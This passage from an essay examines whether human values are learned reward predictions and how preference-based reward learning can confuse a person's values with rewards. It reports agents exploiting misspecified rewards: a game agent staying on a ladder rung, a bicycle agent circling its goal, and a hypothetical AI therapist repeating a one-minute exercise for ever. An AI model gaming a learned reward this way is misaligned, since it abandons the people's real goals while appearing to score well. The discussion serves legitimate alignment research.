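Byrnes gives the most detailed answer. The smoker can think about smoking, and he can also think about his urge to smoke. The second thought has negative valence because the urge makes it harder to quit. Byrnes suggests that the valence of a whole thought is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts. Suppose the taste of the cigarette has a valence of +6 and being someone who broke his promise has a valence of −8. If he gives 80% of his attention to the taste and 20% to the promise, the thought has a valence of 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 8 = +3.2, and he smokes. If those shares are reversed, the valence is 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 8 = −5.2, and he doesn't.

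This also explains why he is sincere when he announces that he will quit. Saying so makes him think about how others will see him, while the cigarettes he will have to refuse are still in the future. In the evening, he could be tasting a cigarette within moments, and the people he told are no longer around.

Shard theory gives a similar description, in which one shard becomes active near cigarettes and another when he thinks about his family. Opponents of Herd's proposal prefer this kind of answer. One of them writes that his own reward circuits would rate heroin very highly if he took it, and that his refusal to take it is stored in the actor. Herd replies that the critic also evaluates the consequences a person foresees. When he thinks about heroin, he also thinks about poverty and withdrawal, which the critic rates as terrible.

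These answers all explain the conflict, but none explains why the wish to quit is more truly the smoker's own. In Byrnes's calculation, the same +6 and −8 can produce either decision, depending on how the smoker divides his attention. A defender of (c) could reply that a person's real values are the predictions he would make with all the relevant facts in mind. This is the best reply available, and it fits what people usually mean when they regret a lapse. But the defender would then have to define "relevant" and decide whether the taste of the cigarette deserves a fifth of the smoker's attention or half.

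### A value that outlives its reward

A woman took up the piano as a child because her father praised her playing. He died twenty years ago, and she still plays alone every evening. If his praise was the only reward, simple TD learning predicts that she would have stopped. Suppose playing had a value of 10 when he died and the learning rate is 0.1. Each evening without praise multiplies the value by 0.9, so after 50 evenings it is 10 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.05.

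The pianist may have other rewards, such as the music itself or pride in her skill. Most pianists probably do, and their case is no problem for TD learning. Sotala distinguishes instrumental values from "intrinsic" ones, which survive the loss of their original reward. But the TD rule treats the two alike, so he would need to explain why intrinsic values survive.

Some values survive because nobody tests them. A person who fears snakes and never goes to the zoo has no harmless visits to learn from, so the value stays at −9. This can't explain why the pianist's value survives, since she tests it every evening. The memory-erasure experiments don't explain it either, because even mice that kept their memory of the tone stopped licking when no sugar came.

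In Byrnes's model, when no innate drive is active, the learned guess becomes the actual valence, which the brain then treats as confirmation of the guess. Byrnes calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. If the learned guess determines the valence completely, a value of 10 remains 10 for as long as the same thought lasts. If an innate signal of 0 has a weight of 10%, the valence is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the guess falls by 0.1 × (10 − 9) = 0.1 the first evening. It is still about 6 after 50 evenings, but it falls below 1 within a year. So the value lasts twenty years only if innate signals have almost no influence on it, and then it is no longer a prediction of reward in any useful sense, because the absence of reward can't correct it.

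A learned policy can outlast its reward more easily. The slot-machine player's tendencies, for example, change only when a payout differs from the average. Suppose the tendency to play the piano is 5, the average payout is 1 and all payouts then stop. If the average halves each evening, the differences are −1, −0.5, −0.25 and so on, which add up to −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the tendency falls only to 4.8 and stays there, because a payout of 0 is no longer worse than average.

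But if the rest of her life keeps the average at 1, every evening at the piano lowers the tendency by 0.1, and the tendency reaches 0 after 50 evenings. On this account, an unrewarded habit should last longer in a life with few other rewards. Shard theorists also suggest that a shard can keep from weakening by leading the person into situations that use it, but they have not specified this precisely enough to test.

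Part of a value can also persist in how a person divides up her options, apart from the numbers assigned to them. For Masha, the former believer in Aronowitz's example, extinction could reduce the value of keeping the dietary laws to zero, but "meat" and "dairy" would remain on her list of options. Aronowitz argues that the way people divide up possibilities is part of how they value things, not just a reflection of it. Sotala's account of concepts suggests that Masha's list is itself a product of past rewards, but Aronowitz argues that this is not true of people in general.

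### A principle that is never repaid

Guards tell a prisoner that they will shoot him unless he names his friends. He believes them and stays silent. Suppose the rest of his life has a value of 20 if he talks. If he doesn't, nothing follows his death, so a value function would favor silence only if those few minutes were worth more than 20.

The usual reply is that he expects guilt. A life spent knowing that he had betrayed his friends might be worth −30, so silence would be better even if its value were 0. Innate social rewards of the kind Byrnes proposes could be that strong. The reply can be tested with a case much like the button that sends reward signals to the brain. Suppose the guards also offer a drug that will make the prisoner forget what he did. The drug would remove the guilt and return the value of talking to 20, so a man choosing by his future rewards should now talk. Many people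 would say that they would still refuse to talk, and that the drug would make the betrayal worse. They might not act as they say, but a theory of human values should at least explain why they give that answer.

Byrnes can explain it because valence belongs to the present thought. "I will betray my friends and forget it" includes "I will betray my friends", and the prisoner finds that part repellent now, whatever he expects to feel later. De Font-Reaulx can explain it because, on his view, the value function predicts basic value rather than the reward signal. Both explanations weaken the connection between what the prisoner values and the rewards he will receive.

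On a policy account, the prisoner may have learned as a child not to tell on his friends. The tendency was rewarded then, and it can persist now without a forecast to justify it. Millidge would add that the prisoner knows from many stories what a loyal person does in his situation. Sotala also allows for this kind of learning, since he mentions possible evidence that people permanently absorb their peers' norms between the ages of 9 and 15.

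It is less clear what should happen when the person survives. An accountant might report a fraud, lose her career, get no thanks and still say she would do it again. Losing her career would produce a large negative prediction error in a value learner, and a policy learner should also become less likely to repeat an action that turned out so badly. If her commitment really hasn't weakened, neither simple account predicts this. Each would have to add a reward, such as self-respect, or explain why a principle learned early resists later punishment.

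### Ends and means

The value function might assign a value of 8 to both a man's savings and his oldest friendship. He wants the savings for what they can buy and the friendship for its own sake, but the two values don't show this difference.

Suppose he learns that his currency will be worthless tomorrow. If he works out values when he chooses, the value of his savings falls to 0 at once. If he learns instead that his friend can no longer do him any favours, the value of the friendship may hardly change. The savings and the friendship already differed before the news, in his knowledge of what leads to what and in what he finds rewarding. A defender of (c) can therefore reply that the brain does distinguish ends from means, although not in the value function alone. This is a good reply, but it changes the claim, because a person's values would then include the reward function and a model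 of the world as well as the value function.

Herd puts subgoals and values on a single scale, which gives up the sharp distinction between them. The behaviour of misers gives this view some support. Someone who saves for security can become unable to spend, which is easy to understand if the savings have acquired a stored value of their own. Yet people readily notice when this has happened to someone else, and they consider it a mistake. A theory that records only one number for money and one for security cannot account for that judgement. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that confusing means with ends also causes trouble for anyone who learns a person's goals from outside.

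The simple form of shard theory has the same problem, because a strong tendency to save or to visit a friend contains no record of its purpose either. A shard theorist can add that people plan, and that the friendship shard uses their knowledge of the world. But a planner has to compare the outcomes it foresees, and whatever it uses to compare them will look a lot like a value.

### How to tell a prediction from a policy

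The two accounts often describe the same behaviour equally well, because a critic can train an actor until their outputs agree. Their predictions differ when an experimenter intervenes, or when experience has left the policy poorly matched to the rewards.

| Test | If choices use predicted reward | If choices come from a trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the value signal just before a choice | The choice changes at once | The choice stays the same, though later learning may suffer |
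| Offer two options that have always paid equally | Little preference between them | Possibly a strong preference for the one that training happened to favour |
| Combine options that the person has only met in separate pairs | The person picks the one that paid more | The person may pick the one that was better within its own pair |

The first test would give the most direct evidence for a value account. The experiment that silenced the lateral orbital area in mice came close to this test, and its result favours a value account, though that area might store preferences instead. The third test has given evidence against a value account in people who chose between winning and losing symbols, although values stored relative to each pair's average could also explain that result.

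Researchers can't switch off a person's estimate of how valuable freedom is for half a second, so the evidence on human values will have to be less direct. They could study people who learn from a reliable source that something they value will bring them much less than they expected. If people's attachment to it weakens in proportion, before they experience any disappointment, they were probably relying on a prediction that they could recompute. If it doesn't weaken, they may be following a trained tendency, or they may value the thing for its own sake rather than for what they expected it to bring.

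## Inferring values when people choose by predicted reward

Developers of AI systems face the same difficulty when they try to infer what people want from their choices. If people choose by predicted reward, they often choose something only as a means, as Miriam did when she got her flu vaccination. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, an AI assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes the taste and chose them for her health, the assistant would do better to find her a healthier ice cream.

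### Learning a reward function from comparisons

Few people could write down a reward for every situation, so developers often ask them to compare things instead. In a method that Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, a person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes the usual model of these choices. Each clip gets a score, which is the sum of the rewards of its steps, and the probability that the person picks clip A over clip B is

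P(A) = σ(score of A − score of B), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the two scores are equal, A has a 50% probability of being chosen, and if A's score is higher by 1, the probability is 73%. A program adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the person's choices as well as possible. Developers then train an agent to collect as much of the learned reward as it can. They train language models in a similar way, using pairs of answers instead of clips.

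This model assumes that nothing after the end of a clip affects the choice. The cook from the vegetables example violates that assumption. Suppose she compares a clip of someone chopping the vegetables with a clip of someone eating the biscuit. Because she looks ahead to the meal, she rates chopping at 6.2 and the biscuit at 3, so she picks the chopping clip 96% of the time. The program can fit these choices only by inferring that chopping is 3.2 points more rewarding than eating a biscuit, when it is actually 4 points less rewarding. A kitchen robot trained on the inferred rewards might keep chopping vegetables even if nobody cooked them.

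Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, add the missing term to the score:

score = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + V(s_T)

Here V(s_T) is the value the person places on the situation at the end of the clip, whether or not that estimate is correct. Marklund and colleagues then ask what happens if people choose by this score while the program leaves out V. They prove that in the simplest case, where people compare two single steps from the same starting point, the program learns the value function in place of the reward function. The reward of the shared starting point cancels, so the person's choice depends only on the difference in value between the two end points. The program can match the choices only if its rewards differ by the same amount. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons that link all the situations to one another. With longer clips, the program learns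 a mixture of reward and value.

They call such a mixture *conflation* and define it by

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV

where r̂ is the learned reward and β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation. The constants c (which must be positive) and k are there because stretching or shifting all the rewards does not change which policy is best.

### Getting stuck at the means

Rewarding an agent for reaching situations that people value can be disastrous, as Marklund and colleagues show with a three-state example. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where nothing happens. From there it can reach a means, which brings a reward of −1, and from the means it can reach an end, which brings a large reward M. The agent has two actions, "move" and "stay". In the proofs in the paper's extended version, an agent that tries to move from the common state leaves it with probability ε (epsilon).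 With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the numbers are as follows.

| State | Effect of "move" | True reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 1% chance of reaching the means, otherwise no change | 0 | 0 |
| Means | Leads to the end | −1 | 97.06 |
| End | Leads back to the common state | 100 | 99.03 |

The agent can also stay at the means indefinitely, but it cannot stay at the end. If it always moves on from the means, a full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99. This gives 0.97 per step, the highest average possible. Without discounting, a state's value is the total future reward above this average, relative to starting in the common state. The end is worth 100 − 0.97 = 99.03, and the means is worth −1 − 0.97 + 99.03 = 97.06.

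Suppose the program has learned V as its reward. An agent that stays at the means collects 97.06 of learned reward per step, while one that keeps moving averages (97.06 + 99.03)/102 = 1.92. Staying looks about fifty times better by that measure, but its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. The end does not have to be very good for this to happen. With ε = 0.01, any M above about 1.01 is enough.

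A small degree of conflation can have the same effect:

| β | Learned reward per step for staying at the means | Learned reward per step for moving on | True reward per step of the policy that looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 0.03 | 1.94 | 1.00 | −1 |
| 1 | 97.06 | 1.92 | −1 |

The switch happens just above β = 0.02. For small ε and large M, the threshold is roughly ε + 1/M, so it falls as the end becomes rarer and more rewarding. This gives a concrete form of the main theorem, in which any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, has values of M and ε for which the policy that looks best earns −1 per step.

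An environment is vulnerable in this way when the agent can't return often to the situations with high reward, but can return often to one with a high value and a reward well below average. The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* is such an environment. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ends the game. When Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward function in 2018, it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute at first, then for longer. If the learned reward favours these short successes, and a cured patient stops coming, the system could get the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise for ever.

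The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general result to future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings, where the learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V. The ladder example suggests that the problem is not confined to the three-state example, but it comes from a single video game and so doesn't show how common the problem is.

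### Rewarding progress

Developers often want to reward useful intermediate steps because it speeds up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this safely. One assigns each state any number Φ (phi), called its *potential*, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from s to s′. Over a whole course of action, almost everything cancels:

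[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The total depends only on where the agent starts, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, no other change except scaling or shifting the rewards is guaranteed not to alter which policy is best.

Value is a natural choice of potential. In the three-state example, with γ = 1, the agent would get a bonus of 97.06 for reaching the means and 1.97 for going on to the end, then lose 99.03 on returning to the common state, so the bonuses for a full round add up to 0. Staying at the means brings no bonus because V doesn't change, so the agent still receives −1 per step there and does better by moving on. Learning V as a reward removes this incentive, because the agent receives the full 97.06 again on each step at the means, without the value of its previous state being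 subtracted.

A 1998 bicycle simulation by Randløv and Alstrøm had a related fault. It rewarded the agent for getting closer to its goal, and the agent learned to ride around the goal indefinitely. If the reward had been based on a potential, moving away from the goal would have cancelled the reward for approaching it.

If V is the potential, the reward plus the bonus is r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the reward prediction error. People who report how good the situation now looks are supplying V, and an agent trained on V can get stuck. Feedback about how much a step has improved or worsened things is closer to a prediction error. If V assumes the best policy, the average error after an action is called the action's *advantage*, which is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. According to Marklund and colleagues, Knox and colleagues found in 2024 that replacing the reward with the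 advantage leaves the best policies unchanged in theory. In their experiments, however, agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

### Attempts to separate the two

Marklund and Van Roy propose that the program should learn r and V together. They tested this with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew that the robot couldn't pass through walls. The other wrongly believed that a robot leaving the grid on one side would reappear on the opposite side, and so placed a high value on all the corners. Their choices differed, but the program recovered the same reward function from both, because it could attribute the difference to V.

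This took about 15,000 comparisons to reach a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 squares. Learning slowed further when the researchers made the differences in value larger. Comparing only clips that ended in the same place helped, because V then cancels and any preference has to come from reward. This is easy to arrange on a grid but would be much harder with human lives, because a person's memories are part of the state they end up in. The simulated people also chose by exactly the formula that the program was fitting, so the experiment shows that the method can work if the model is right, but it doesn't test whether real people fit the model.

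Comparing complete courses of action is another way to reduce the influence of an imagined future. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this with simulated feedback. It cites Knox and colleagues' finding that *regret* (how far behaviour falls short of the best available) predicts people's choices between clips better than summed reward does.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of regret to text in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. A reader may prefer one half-finished solution to a maths problem over another because it seems to be heading for the right answer, even though it has not earned any reward yet. Their method therefore takes account of how the model that wrote the text was likely to continue. On a standard test of chat answers, a small model trained this way had a length-adjusted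 win rate of 36.6%. The same model reached 23.9% with the widely used DPO method and 34.7% with KTO, which is based on a theory of how people weigh gains and losses.

These results are better evidence that the method is useful than that human preferences express regret, because the training preferences were synthetic and another AI model judged the answers. KTO also did better on a second test. Regret also takes people's expectations into account without separating them from their goals. Marklund and Van Roy point out that if someone wrongly believes that going left is a shortcut, a program that assumes they know the grid will infer that they find something rewarding on the left.

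*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (November 2026) learns two value functions from people's corrections of a robot, one for before the person steps in and one for after. Nobody can observe the person's own value function, so the researchers check whether the learned ones reveal where the person wanted the robot to go. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks people to label the reasons for their choices but keeps the older model, which scores a clip by the rewards within it. Reasons might help distinguish means from ends if people could answer "because of what it leads to" and the model could represent that answer.

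### Mistakes and values

All these methods assume that people tend to pick whatever they expect to be better. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask how much an observer could learn without any such assumption. They model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. They suppose the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. The remaining task is to infer p and R from that behaviour.

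It turns out that any reward function will do, given a suitable planner. The cook's behaviour, for example, fits all of these descriptions:

| What she finds rewarding | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Eating the meal, but not the chores | She plans ahead and picks the best option |
| Whatever she happens to do, including chopping | She takes the largest immediate reward |
| Nothing at all | She would act this way whatever the rewards were |
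| The chores, while she hates the meal | She plans ahead and picks the worst option |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Describing someone who is indifferent to everything, or who finds whatever they do rewarding, takes hardly more code than describing the behaviour itself. The description of the cook who hates meals differs from that of the ordinary cook only by two minus signs, one in the reward function and one in the planner.

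A realistic account of human error is probably longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to specify many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but do not prove it. If they are right, a preference for simple explanations would favour the absurd ones. An AI system that relied on behaviour alone could not rule out a loss at least half as bad as the worst possible.

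People nevertheless judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Marklund and Van Roy's method also relies on a normative assumption, that people are more likely to pick the clip they score higher. Since V can be wrong in any way, the method allows for false beliefs, but it doesn't allow for every kind of error. If a woman keeps picking a chocolate out of habit after she has decided against it, the method has to assign the chocolate a high reward or a high value.

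### What the brain could add

Knowledge of how people learn and choose might supply the missing assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player who has an excellent hand and stays in against an opponent who is acting as if his is even better. She may want to win the money, and expect to because the odds favour her hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but they lead to the same choice. Someone who could read the procedure in her head would see whether she was calculating from the cards or from his behaviour, but they would first have to know what each part of the procedure stood for, and the parts of a brain are not labelled.

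For reward and value, research on dopamine has identified some of the parts. The TD rule can be rearranged to give

r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′)

For the trained monkey's juice, δ is 0, V(s) is 1 and no further value follows, so r = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. Someone who could measure both the error and the prediction could therefore work out the reward, which can't be inferred from the choice or the dopamine response alone. Recordings are also evidence against some of the stranger descriptions of the cook. If she cared only about immediate reward, her brain would not need lasting predictions like those in the striatum of trained mice.

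This is far from possible for the things people care about most. Even a complete set of measurements would leave some of the ambiguity. If we reverse the signs of r, V and δ and suppose that the animal chooses the *lowest* value, the equations still hold and predict the same behavior. To exclude that reading, we have to assume that a burst of dopamine marks something good for the animal. This is reasonable when a rat licks its lips at sugar, but less so when an animal wants something it doesn't like.

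Addictive drugs are a more practical example of the same problem. If a drug adds a boost, D, to the prediction error, an observer who calculates the reward from the equation will get r + D. A user who is trying to quit would probably call D a distortion and not part of what they value. The observer may well agree, but that judgement is also a normative assumption and doesn't come from the recordings.
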